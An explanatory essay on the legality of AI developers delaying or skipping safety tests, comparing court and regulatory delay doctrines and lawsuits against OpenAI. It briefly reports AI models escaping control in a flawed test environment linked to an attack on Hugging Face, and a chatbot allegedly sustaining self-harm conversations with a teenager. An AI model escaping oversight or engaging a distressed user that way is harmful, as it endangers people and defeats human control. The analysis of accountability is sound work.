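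The second set of accusations came in September. In May, OpenAI had published a Frontier Governance Framework to meet the new law. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reports that under this framework OpenAI will assess each new model for the risk of cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, and give it a tier from one to three for each risk. But the system cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September contained no tiers.

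OpenAI said it was "confident" that it had complied. It called the Preparedness Framework "the foundation" of its approach and said the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations. These statements don't explain why the tiers are missing.

A missing tier doesn't always mean that testing was skipped. OpenAI did evaluate Astra's ability to carry out cyberattacks and gave it the highest rating in the Preparedness Framework, so for that danger the omission may be mostly one of documentation. The omission is more serious for loss of control because, according to the Midas Project, the Preparedness Framework has no assessment for it. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI ran the relevant tests without assigning a tier, assigned a tier without publishing it, or never made the assessment. Only in the last case would the complaint be about missing testing.

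The omission could matter in Europe too. Every signatory of the EU Code must assess the same four dangers, and the Code also requires risk tiers for them. If OpenAI relies on the Code, its Model Report should show the AI Office whether the company assessed Astra for loss of control, even if the public never sees that information.

### What California has done

In February, the California attorney general's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. In August, it opened a formal investigation into the attack on Hugging Face. At the end of September, the office announced a subpoena to OpenAI in *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026), which said the state was also monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California law.

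On 16 November, California sued OpenAI. The title page of the Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because a claim of unlawful business practices under the Unfair Competition Law can rest on a breach of another statute.

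The state's complaint concerns dangerous testing rather than late testing. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, failed to follow its own internal policies, and misled the public about how closely it supervised the tests. Running the same tests earlier would not have addressed these allegations and might have made matters worse. The suit therefore won't necessarily settle whether the missing risk tiers broke the law.

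OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). He said OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards, published technical and independent reports, and engaged constructively with the attorney general. But the attorney general's office said the full scope of the problem was unknown because OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

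The state is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. At that rate, a defendant would need 400 violations to owe $1 million, the maximum for one violation of SB 53. But the state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and a court order changing how the company tests. For a company of OpenAI's size, the order could matter more than the fines. When the article appeared in mid-November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

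### Audits and other American laws

New York's RAISE Act, another law on frontier AI, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315 provides for audits from 2028. Audits could address a weakness in California's system, where outsiders can mostly only compare a company's published documents with each other. If auditors can see internal records and check more than whether the framework is well designed, they could find out whether a test had finished when managers approved the release.

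Some federal legislators have proposed a bill that would require developers of the most powerful models to submit them for independent security audits, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. President Trump, by contrast, signed an executive order in 2025 aimed at blocking state laws on AI safety, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. In late September 2026, he and the heads or senior executives of six large technology companies signed a set of principles that includes "robust internal controls". The principles are voluntary, and the promise of internal controls doesn't specify which tests a company must finish before a launch.

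California has continued to add its own rules. Governor Gavin Newsom recently signed two bills meant to strengthen safeguards on AI systems and an order calling for research into a "kill switch" for AI agents that escape control.

### What companies promise in their frameworks

Developers' own frameworks set different triggers for testing. OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, a draft from December 2023, called for evaluations whenever the effective computing power used to train a model had more than doubled. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to repeat evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective computing power and after every three months of fine-tuning. Such triggers can require tests during training, regardless of the launch date, whereas a company that promises only to test before release can leave all its testing to the last few weeks.

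Companies have since loosened some of their promises and tightened others. Anthropic changed its evaluations from every three months to every six, while OpenAI's safety review before internal use moves some checks earlier. Either change could improve safety, so it makes little sense to judge a framework only by how often it requires tests.

Three of the twelve frameworks in METR's December 2025 comparison give no schedule for evaluations. A developer with no schedule can postpone a test for months without breaking its framework. The EU Code requires signatories to specify and justify the points at which they will test, whereas SB 53 mostly leaves the timing to the company.

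In September 2026, developers also pledged to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. OpenAI then made agreements with four evaluators in November. An embedded evaluator could notice in April that a test won't finish before a June launch, while there is still time to add staff or move the date, whereas an auditor who arrives after the launch can only report that the test was missing. But this works only if embedded evaluators can see the testing schedule as well as the model, and can tell someone outside the company when they find a problem.

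### When a company breaks a promise

A company that breaks a purely voluntary promise may face no penalty beyond damage to its reputation. Google got bad press for releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro without the safety report it had promised, but the promise itself gave no regulator the power to punish the company. The disputes over testing time for GPT-4o and o3 took place before California's SB 53 came into force, so the state can't use that law against OpenAI over them.

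SB 53 has since made the promises in the largest developers' published frameworks legally binding, but it doesn't stop a company from changing them. Johnston said the law requires adopting a safety plan, being honest about it and "changing it as needed". A developer that expects to miss a June testing deadline might therefore be able to extend it in May. An investigator should check whether the company had other reasons for the change and whether it also applied the new deadline to later models.

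States can also treat a broken promise as deception. California, for example, alleges that OpenAI misled the public about how carefully it ran its tests. Florida made a different accusation of deception in June 2026, when it sued OpenAI and Sam Altman over the launch of ChatGPT. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker, Florida alleges that the company used deceptive practices and disregarded safety warnings. A similar case about delay could involve a company that tells the public it finishes certain tests before every release, then releases a model without finishing them. A company that never made that statement would be harder to sue in this way.

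Companies sometimes keep expensive promises without a court order. In August 2026, OpenAI paused some internal work on Astra until it had stronger security controls. The company said stricter security for training and testing had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Fortune (2026).

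## How do courts and regulators judge delay in other fields?

Courts and regulators in several fields already consider why something was late and what damage the delay did, and both questions apply to a late safety test. None of their standards was written for AI models or governs how developers test models in general. They are analogies, and some fit badly. American criminal law has the most developed ranking of reasons for delay. The rules on medicines and online platforms are closer to AI testing because they require a company to study the risks of its own product.

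### A murder trial postponed sixteen times

In July 1958, intruders beat an elderly couple to death in Christian County, Kentucky. The police arrested Silas Manning and Willie Barker. Prosecutors believed they couldn't convict Barker unless Manning testified against him, so they tried Manning first. Convicting him of both murders took six trials, because two juries couldn't agree and an appeals court overturned two convictions. Meanwhile the state obtained 16 postponements of Barker's trial, which began in October 1963, more than five years after his arrest.

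The U.S. Supreme Court's *Barker v. Wingo* (1972) sets out how to decide whether a delay in bringing a defendant to trial violates the constitutional right to a speedy trial. The Court refused to set a time limit because the Constitution doesn't specify one, but it left legislatures free to do so. It also rejected the rule that defendants give up the right for any period before they ask for a trial. Courts must instead weigh four factors, none of which is decisive alone: the length of the delay, the reason for it, whether the defendant asserted the right, and any harm the delay caused the defendant.

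A court considers the other factors only if the delay is long enough, and that threshold depends on the type of case. A delay that is reasonable before a complicated conspiracy trial may be far too long for an ordinary street crime.

The court then ranked the reasons for delay. A deliberate attempt to hamper the defence counts heavily against the government. Negligence or overcrowded courts count less heavily, but still count because the government, not the defendant, is responsible for running the courts. A valid reason, such as a missing witness, justifies an appropriate delay. Overcrowding is the most relevant of these to AI testing, since developers often blame delays on a shortage of evaluators or machines. Under *Barker*, a shortage makes a delay less blameworthy but does not excuse it.

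The court recognised three kinds of prejudice: time in jail, anxiety, and damage to the defence. It considered the last the most serious, because a defendant who can't prepare properly may not get a fair trial. Such damage is also hard to prove, because although a witness's death is easy to show, nobody can list what living witnesses have forgotten.

Barker lost, even though the court found a strong excuse for only seven months of the delay, when an important witness was ill. He had spent ten months in jail and more than four years under suspicion, but he had lost no witnesses, and the trial transcript showed only two trivial memory lapses. More importantly, he hadn't wanted a trial. He had let the first 11 postponements pass without objection, apparently hoping that a jury would acquit Manning and the case against Barker would collapse. Two justices wrote separately that he would have won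 if he had not so clearly gone along with the delay.

This third factor, the defendant's own objections, applies least well to AI testing. Barker had a lawyer who knew about each postponement and could object. The people who use an untested model don't know that anyone postponed a test, so it would be unreasonable to count their silence against them. An employee or outside evaluator may object, but neither speaks for the public.

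Delay also causes a different kind of harm in AI testing. Barker waited for his trial under suspicion, whereas a developer that postpones a test releases the model anyway, which is more like punishing a defendant before the trial.

### When nobody can show the damage

Marc Doggett's case was about government carelessness. A grand jury indicted him in February 1980 for conspiring to import and distribute cocaine, but he had left for Colombia by the time police came to arrest him. The Drug Enforcement Administration learned in 1981 that he was under arrest in Panama and asked the authorities there to send him back, but it never followed up. In September 1982 he walked through customs in New York without being stopped, because the entry for him in the customs computer had expired two years earlier.

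Doggett married, earned a degree, found a job managing computer operations and lived under his own name. In September 1988, eight and a half years after his indictment, the Marshals Service ran a credit check on people with outstanding warrants and found him within minutes. His wife said she hadn't known about the charges until his arrest, and the government offered no evidence that Doggett had known about them either.

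In *Doggett v. United States* (1992), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled five to four in favour of a defendant who couldn't identify any witness or document he had lost because of the delay in bringing him to trial. The Court reasoned that very long delays can make a trial unreliable in ways that nobody can identify, so a court may sometimes presume that the delay harmed the defence.

How readily a court presumes that delay harmed the defence depends on the reason for the delay. If the government had pursued Doggett with reasonable diligence, he would have lost unless he could show specific damage to his defence, however long the search took. If it had delayed in bad faith to gain an advantage at trial, he would almost automatically have won. Negligence falls in between, and courts should tolerate it less the longer it lasts. The government's negligence caused six years of delay in Doggett's case,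 about six times the delay that normally leads a court to examine a case.

The government could have tried to rebut the presumption by proving that his defence was unharmed, but the court acknowledged that this would probably have been impossible. Other courts have applied the presumption to shorter delays. Justia's *State v. Inzunza* summarises a Nevada supreme court decision in which the state took 26 months to arrest a man it had already charged. The court attributed the delay to gross negligence, presumed prejudice and found that the state had failed to rebut that presumption.

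Justice Clarence Thomas objected in dissent that Doggett had suffered none of the harms the speedy-trial right is meant to prevent. Doggett had not been jailed, and he could hardly have worried about charges he didn't know about. This is a serious objection, because a court that presumes harm will sometimes grant a remedy to people who suffered none.

The presumption is harder to defend for a late safety test, because a developer that has kept the released version of its model can usually still run the test, whereas nobody can restore a witness's memory from 1980. A reassuring result is evidence that the delay concealed no danger of the kind the test measures, though it doesn't make the decision to release the model any less reckless. A presumption makes more sense if the developer has deleted that version or still refuses to test it.

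### Waiting to bring charges

American courts are more forgiving when the state delays before it charges anyone. In *United States v. Lovasco* (1977), a U.S. Supreme Court case, the defendant was accused of possessing eight guns stolen from the mail and dealing in firearms without a licence. A postal inspector had gathered most of the evidence within a month, but prosecutors did not obtain an indictment until more than 18 months after the alleged crimes. By then two potential witnesses had died: the defendant's brother and a man the defendant later named as the source of some of the guns.

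The court held that a defendant who complains about a delay before charges generally has to show that it actually prejudiced the defence, and that judges must then also consider the reason for the delay. Delay to gain a tactical advantage over the accused is improper, but the court allowed delay for further investigation even if it somewhat damages the defence. A prosecutor forced to charge people as soon as the evidence seemed sufficient might bring doubtful cases too early, or miss other people involved in the crime. The court also didn't want judges to overrule prosecutors merely because they disagreed about when to bring charges.

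A footnote mentions a middle category, reckless delay. In it, the court recorded the government's concession that a delay might also be unconstitutional if prosecutors recklessly disregarded known circumstances that suggested an appreciable risk to the defence. There was no evidence of recklessness in the case, so the court didn't decide whether it would be enough.

The justices disagreed about how to establish the reason for the delay. At the trial court's hearing, the government made no systematic attempt to explain the delay, and the judge found it unjustified. Government lawyers later said in briefs that investigators had been looking for other people involved in the theft, and the majority assumed they were speaking in good faith. Justice John Paul Stevens dissented because this explanation was not in evidence. He thought it reasonable to infer that the prosecutor had been busy with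 cases he considered more important.

Stevens's approach is the better one for safety tests, where a reason that a developer gives only after a complaint is also weak evidence.

*Lovasco* left the details to lower courts, which then disagreed over the proper standard, according to a brief by the U.S. Department of Justice. Some have required an improper purpose as well as prejudice, while others have weighed the prejudice against the prosecutors' reasons for the delay. The standard matters when those reasons are innocent but weak. In the Michigan case discussed in the brief, the state blamed a shortage of laboratory technicians, but this did not explain 94 days of the delay. The state's courts found that the prejudice outweighed the reasons. A court that required an improper purpose would probably have ruled for the prosecution.

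Both approaches place a real burden on the defendant. In another case, the Department of Justice defended a ruling against a man who said that witnesses had forgotten events and documents had been destroyed. He lost because he hadn't explained how the missing testimony or documents would have helped him.

*Lovasco* offers little support for an AI developer that releases a model before investigating its safety. The developer might compare its postponed test to the investigative delay that *Lovasco* permits, since both involve taking more time to get things right. But the prosecutors in *Lovasco* put off their decision while they gathered information, and a developer that did the same would postpone its release.

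### Lost emails and the intent to deprive

A missing test result leaves a gap in the evidence, and courts have rules for gaps that a party to a lawsuit creates. Federal Rule of Civil Procedure 37(e), which took its present form in December 2015, covers emails and other electronic information that a party should have kept for a lawsuit. It applies if the party lost the information by failing to take reasonable steps to preserve it and nobody can restore or replace it.

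The rule then separates repairing the harm from punishing the party responsible. If the loss prejudiced the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that prejudice, even if there was no bad motive. For example, the judge might let the other side tell the jury about the missing emails.

A judge may impose the most severe measures only after finding that the party that lost the information intended to deprive the other side of it. The judge may then tell the jury to presume that the information was unfavourable, or decide the whole case against that party. Even gross negligence doesn't meet the intent requirement, which Allman (2024) describes as "specific intent".

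Joseph (2015) explains that once a judge has found such intent, the rule lets the jury assume that the lost evidence was unfavourable to the party that destroyed it, without separate proof of prejudice. This makes sense because someone who destroys an email to keep it from an opponent probably expects it to help the opponent. It also stops the culprit from benefiting from the fact that nobody can now say what the email contained. But a finding of intent does not oblige the judge to impose a severe measure. *Amended Rule 37(e)*, an article in the journal *Judicature*, reports that the drafters revised their explanatory note to emphasise that culpability alone does not justify one.

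The rule would fit a developer that ran a test, disliked the result and deleted it when a lawsuit was likely. It fits a postponed test poorly, because there was never a result to preserve. The inference is also weaker for a postponed test, because the manager who postpones it can only guess what it would show, while someone who deletes an email has usually had a chance to read it.

### Agencies that never decide

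Government agencies sometimes leave requests unanswered for years. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, American courts can compel an agency to take action it has "unreasonably delayed". The leading case is *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), usually called *TRAC*, in which several non-profit groups asked the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to make the Federal Communications Commission decide matters it had left pending.

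The court listed six considerations:

1. A "rule of reason" governs how long an agency may take.
2. A timetable set by Congress can show what is reasonable.
3. Delay is less tolerable when human health and welfare are at stake than in purely economic regulation.
4. Courts should consider whether speeding up one decision would disrupt more important work.
5. They should consider what interests the delay harms and how badly.
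6. They need not find any impropriety behind the delay to call it unreasonable.

The sixth consideration sets *TRAC* apart from most of criminal law, because it lets a court find an agency too slow even if the agency was honest and overworked. This is possible partly because the remedy is mild. The court doesn't punish anyone, and in *TRAC* it didn't order an immediate decision. It kept control of the case and had the Commission report on its progress. The same court was stricter in a later case, when it gave an energy regulator 45 days to respond to a petition about threatened fish that the regulator had ignored for more than six years.

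The fourth factor often helps the agency, because almost every agency can point to other urgent work. Gavoor and Platt (2025) call the factors malleable and increasingly ineffective, and would replace them with a more structured analysis of how the agency operates and what deadlines Congress has set. Tutt, Callahan and colleagues (2026) petitioned the Supreme Court in February to consider whether judges should drop the six factors and apply the words of the statute instead.

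*TRAC* is a poor fit for private companies because it depends on a duty to the public to make a decision. Agencies have such duties under statute, but an AI developer may have no legal duty to run a particular test. The remedy also governs only future conduct. An order to finish a cyberattack test within 45 days would be useful while the model was still in use, but it would not help people whom attackers had already harmed.

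### Safety studies of medicines already on sale

American drug regulation comes closer, because it requires companies to investigate their own products on a schedule. After approving a medicine, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can require the company to do further safety studies. Section 505(o) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires the company to submit a timetable for each study and report on its progress. A company that misses the timetable violates the law unless it shows "good cause", and the FDA decides what qualifies.

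This puts the burden on the party that knows why the study is late. The FDA doesn't have to prove that managers feared the result or that a single patient came to harm. The company has to explain, for instance, that too few people have the disease for it to recruit enough volunteers. If it can't, the Act sets penalties of up to $250,000 for a violation, and they can grow to $10 million in one proceeding if the company persists after a written notice. (The FDA adjusts these amounts for inflation.)

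The FDA also gives each study an official status. A study is "pending" if it has not begun but isn't yet late, "ongoing" if it is on or ahead of schedule, and "delayed" if it is behind. The agency compares progress with the original schedule, even if it has since agreed to a new one, so a company can't remove the "delayed" label just by negotiating a later date. This public label doesn't imply wrongdoing, since a study can be late for an excellent reason, but it does mean that someone should ask for the reason.

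A stricter regime applies to medicines that get *accelerated approval*. The FDA grants this for serious diseases when early evidence, such as a shrinking tumour, makes a benefit reasonably likely but doesn't prove that patients live longer or feel better. The company must usually confirm the benefit in a further trial. If it fails to conduct that trial with "due diligence", the FDA can withdraw the approval through a faster procedure than usual. Due diligence depends on how seriously the company pursued the trial, so a company that recruited slowly despite trying hard is in a better position than one that hardly tried.

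These trials still often run late. In a 2022 report, *Delays in Confirmatory Trials for Drug Applications Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval Raise Concerns*, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services looked at 278 applications that had received accelerated approval. Confirmatory trials were incomplete for 104 of them, and 35 of those (34%) had at least one trial past its original completion date. The figures don't show how many companies had a good reason for the delay.

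Recruitment is one genuine difficulty, because once doctors can prescribe a medicine, patients have less reason to join a trial in which they might get something else. The company also has less reason to hurry, since it is already earning money from the medicine. In December 2022, Congress let the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval, and made companies report on progress about every six months. AI developers similarly have less reason to hurry with a test if they leave it until after release.

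The main weakness of the analogy is that a medicine on sale has already passed a regulator's review. The later studies fill gaps that the FDA knew about when it approved the drug. An AI developer can release a model with a gap that nobody outside the company knows about. Drug studies can also take years, whereas a developer may replace its model within months, before a slow penalty procedure ends.

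### Online platforms and risky new features

Article 34 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the serious risks of their services every year and before they deploy any feature that is likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The rule applies to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for an intentional or negligent breach. It can therefore punish careless delay as well as deliberate delay, and it doesn't have to prove that the feature hurt anyone.

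The Commission first enforced this deadline against TikTok. In April 2024 the company launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain. The app gave users points for watching videos, liking posts and inviting friends, and they could exchange the points for rewards such as shopping vouchers. The Commission worried that this might be addictive, especially for children. It gave TikTok 24 hours to hand over its risk assessment, but TikTok did not do so in time.

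On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings, suspecting that TikTok had launched the programme without first assessing its risks diligently. It also threatened to suspend the rewards, which it can do in urgent cases before it finishes investigating. Two days later, TikTok suspended them. In August the company promised to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and not to launch another to get round this commitment. The Commission made the promise legally binding and closed the case, 105 days after opening it.

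The case ended without a fine or a finding that TikTok broke the law. It shows how quickly a regulator can act when the law requires a document to exist by the launch date. The Commission only had to ask for the assessment, and nobody had to establish why TikTok hadn't supplied it. However, a company might have a document ready that contains very little, and judging whether an assessment was diligent takes longer than checking whether the company submitted it.

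A second case concerns an AI system directly. On 26 January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings against X over the features of Grok, xAI's chatbot, that X had built into its social network. People had used Grok to make sexualised images of real people, and the Commission was concerned that some of these might amount to child sexual abuse material. Among other things, the Commission was examining whether X had assessed the features' risks and sent it a report on them before deploying the features. Opening proceedings doesn't establish that X broke the law.

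This comes closer to AI safety testing than the other examples, but the duty belongs to X as the operator of a very large platform. It covers what Grok might do to people through the social network, and would not in itself require anyone to test whether the underlying model can help build a weapon. Article 34 would not apply to a developer that offers an equally dangerous model only to a few thousand business customers. An assessment can also consist largely of written analysis, so a platform might meet the deadline without running the test that would have revealed the problem.

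### The tests compared

| Test | What it asks about the reason | What it asks about harm | Who has to show what | What can follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Barker* (delay after charges) | deliberate, negligent or valid? | jail, anxiety or damage to the defence, weighed with the other factors | the government explains the delay; the defendant normally points to prejudice | the court dismisses the charges |
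| *Doggett* (very long delay after charges) | diligence, negligence or bad faith? | the court may presume harm, more readily as time passes | the government must rebut the presumption | the court dismisses the charges |
| *Lovasco* (delay before charges) | investigation or tactical advantage? | actual prejudice, which is necessary but not enough | the defendant shows prejudice; courts differ on the reason | the court dismisses the charges |
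| Rule 37(e), ordinary measures | did the party fail to take reasonable steps? | prejudice to the other side | the judge decides how to assess prejudice | measures that cure the prejudice |
| Rule 37(e), severest measures | intent to deprive the other side? | no separate proof needed | usually the party asking for the measure shows intent | the jury presumes the worst, or the party loses the case |
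| *TRAC* (agency delay) | is the delay reasonable, given other priorities? Bad faith is unnecessary | which interests suffer, and is health at stake? | the person asking for a decision shows unreasonable delay | the court orders the agency to act or report |
| Required drug safety studies | was there good cause? | no proof needed | the company shows good cause | fines |
| Confirmatory drug trials | did the company use due diligence? | no proof needed | the FDA makes the case for withdrawal; the company can contest it | the FDA withdraws approval |
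| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | for a fine, was the breach intentional or negligent? | a likely critical impact on risk, with no proof of actual injury | the platform produces its assessment; the Commission proves a breach | suspension, binding promises or fines |

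## Must an AI developer have meant to delay the tests?

Several American and European laws could make a company liable for releasing a model without a safety test it needed, and most of them apply even if nobody meant to delay the test. Intent mainly affects how severe the consequences are.

Lawyers rank states of mind. Some rules require none, because they concern only the product or statement that caused the damage. A company is *negligent* if it takes less care than a reasonable company would. It is *reckless* if it knows of a serious and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway. ("Conscious disregard", the phrase in California's law on punitive damages, means much the same.) It acts with *intent* if it is trying to cause the result in question.

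Careless delay can be negligent but isn't reckless, because the people who approve the launch think the test is finished. Knowing delay is reckless only if they also realise that the missing test may leave a serious danger undetected. Avoidant delay is intentional, but the manager's aim is to avoid a result, and she may sincerely hope that nobody gets hurt.

### Rules that require no fault

Someone injured by a defective product can sue the maker under *strict liability*, without proving that the maker was careless. In California, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect, or if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Neither standard depends on how long a developer tested its chatbot.

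Testing matters more when the complaint is that the maker failed to warn users. Makers must generally warn of dangers they knew about or that the science of the time could have revealed. If a standard test would have found the danger, the maker can't excuse its failure to warn by saying it never ran the test.

These rules cover products, not services, so whether they apply to a chatbot depends on which it is. OpenAI describes ChatGPT in court filings as a "software based service", according to National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026). Character.AI, another chatbot company, similarly argued that software is not a tangible good when the mother of a 14-year-old who had killed himself sued it. The court refused to dismiss her claim in May 2025, as Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law* reports, but this ruling only let the case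 continue, and it doesn't bind California's courts. In Europe, a new Product Liability Directive expressly treats software as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

In many cases, American consumer law also does not require intent. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act bans deceptive business practices, and a statement can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them, whatever the company believed. The FTC also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. A company would lack that basis if it announced on 1 June that its tests had found no serious cyberattack ability but did not finish those tests until 20 June, even if the results were reassuring. A company that said nothing about its tests would be much harder to accuse of deception.

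An FTC official confirmed to Reuters in September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies. The investigation doesn't show that anyone intended to mislead the public, and the agency won't have to prove intent if it examines the companies' public statements about safety.

States have similar laws. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as making unfounded claims of safety for harmful products. The states also allege that whistleblowers had given OpenAI reason to know of the dangers, and that it rushed from one release to the next with too little safety testing. Iowa adds a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. The short testing mainly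 helps to show that the safety claims were false, so the states don't need to prove why it was short, though the reason may affect the penalties. Arizona's consumer fraud law, for instance, reserves civil penalties for wilful violations, but it counts a violation as wilful if the company should have known better.

California's SB 53 also penalises a large developer for breaking its own safety framework regardless of its state of mind. A developer breaks the law whether it forgets a promised test or cancels it, but a court can consider the difference when setting the penalty.

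### Negligence and good faith

To win a negligence claim over a missing test, an injured person would have to show that a reasonable developer would have run it before release. A developer might reply that its testing windows were no shorter than its rivals'. American courts treat an industry's usual practice as evidence of reasonable care, but they don't have to accept it as sufficient. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held a tugboat owner responsible for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the forecast, although few tug owners supplied radios at the time. A court could similarly find that the whole AI industry tests for too few days.

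A developer's own promises may matter too. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of "negligent undertaking" alongside strict liability, ordinary negligence and unfair competition. Such a claim generally applies when someone takes on a task to protect others and then does it carelessly. A developer that publicly takes on safety testing might face one. The injured person would usually have to show that the careless work increased the danger or that someone relied on the developer's undertaking.

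The EU's AI Act penalises negligence as well as intent. Under Article 101, the European Commission can fine developers of general-purpose models if they "intentionally or negligently" break the relevant rules, supply misleading information or refuse the Commission the access it needs for an evaluation. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since August 2026.

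A developer that neglects a risk assessment because nobody checked the tracker could therefore be fined. Article 101 sets the same maximum fine for deliberate and negligent breaches. When setting the amount, the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach and take account of commitments made under the Code of Practice. It could presumably treat deliberate avoidance as graver than carelessness and impose a larger fine, but this isn't explicit in the article.

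SB 53 is more lenient about false statements than about failures to follow a framework. It forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risks from their models or about how they manage those risks. It also forbids large developers to make such statements about whether they follow their frameworks. But neither ban covers a statement that a developer made in good faith and that was reasonable in the circumstances.

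The exception applies only if a statement was both reasonable and made in good faith. Suppose a company wrongly announces that every promised test finished before launch, and its spokesperson believes this because a colleague told her so. She made the statement in good faith, but whether it was reasonable depends on what the colleague had checked. If he had only glanced at a month-old calendar, the exception probably wouldn't apply. Even if it did, it wouldn't excuse the missing test, because it covers only statements.

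### Conscious disregard

Section 3294 of California's Civil Code allows *punitive damages*, which punish the defendant and are added to the victim's compensation. The victim must prove "oppression, fraud, or malice". Malice includes "despicable" conduct with a wilful and conscious disregard of other people's rights or safety, even if the defendant didn't wish to injure anyone.

The proof for punitive damages must be "clear and convincing", which means that the victim's claim must be highly probable. In an ordinary civil claim, the victim needs to show only that it is more likely than not. The investigator in the earlier example, who put the probability of deliberate delay at 75%, might have enough evidence for an ordinary claim but too little for punitive damages.

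Section 3294 also shields a company from punitive damages for an employee's misconduct unless an officer, director or "managing agent" committed, authorised or later approved it, or knowingly employed an unfit person in conscious disregard of others' safety. California's supreme court has defined managing agents as employees with substantial discretion over decisions that ultimately determine company policy. An engineer who quietly skips a test would not normally count as a managing agent, though a head of safety who decides which tests every release needs might.

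Knowingly delaying a test could meet this standard. If a chief executive reads that a model may help people make nerve agents, and releases it before the test that would show whether it does, a jury could well find conscious disregard. The case would be much weaker if she had read only that the test was running late. Juries do sometimes award punitive damages against technology companies. Lanier Law Firm's *Rachel Lanier Appointed Co-Lead Counsel in California ChatGPT Product Liability Litigation* mentions a $6 million verdict against Meta and YouTube that included them.

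Few rules that might apply to a developer strictly require intent. Fraud does, because section 3294 defines it as an intentional lie or concealment. The harshest measures under Rule 37(e) for destroying electronic evidence also require intent.

### The GPT-4o lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide that April after months of conversations with ChatGPT about harming himself. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025), they claimed wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence. They alleged that OpenAI had rushed GPT-4o to market without adequate testing.

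Two months later, a news alert issued for the family, *OpenAI Deliberately Removed Suicide Prevention Safeguards Twice Before Teen's Death* (2025), announced that the legal theory had moved "from reckless indifference to intentional misconduct". The reason was a change in ChatGPT's instructions, not the length of the tests. According to Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's guidelines had required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content since 2022. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, new guidelines required it to give users space to feel heard and not to "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section on taking care in risky situations.

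The complaint alleges that OpenAI made these changes to keep users engaged. The guidelines it quotes also told ChatGPT to encourage people to seek support and to give them crisis resources, so OpenAI could argue that it was trying to help people whom a flat refusal would have turned away. The family's lawyers preferred this evidence, probably because it leaves much less doubt about intent than a short testing window does. OpenAI rewrote the guidelines deliberately and published both versions with dates.

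The lawyers kept the testing allegations in the amended complaint. They allege that Altman "knowingly accelerated" the launch while "deliberately bypassing critical safety protocols". They also allege that unnamed employees overrode recommendations to delay, and that unnamed investors pressed for an early launch knowing that it would cut testing short. Much of this rests on press reports about the preparedness team's one-week evaluation, which was meant to find catastrophic risks, not dangers to a distressed teenager.

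Another allegation in the complaint relates more closely to Adam's death and draws on the GPT-5 system card from August 2025, which includes results for GPT-4o. When testers asked one harmful question at a time, GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions. In a test with longer conversations, it scored 73.5%. The complaint infers that OpenAI had originally tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions, although it had designed the model for long conversations. If so, this was narrowing. However, the two figures come from different tests, so length alone may not explain the drop, and a later system card can't show every test that OpenAI ran in 2024.

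On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI wrote that it had "learned over time" that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The Raines allege in their complaint that OpenAI either discovered this during the shortened tests and released GPT-4o anyway, or learned it in the following months. If OpenAI knew of the danger at launch, releasing the model could amount to conscious disregard. If it learned later, the launch was at worst negligent in this respect, and the serious accusation would be that OpenAI kept the model on sale after finding out. The phrase "over time" fits later discovery better, but only OpenAI's internal records could rule out that it knew at launch.

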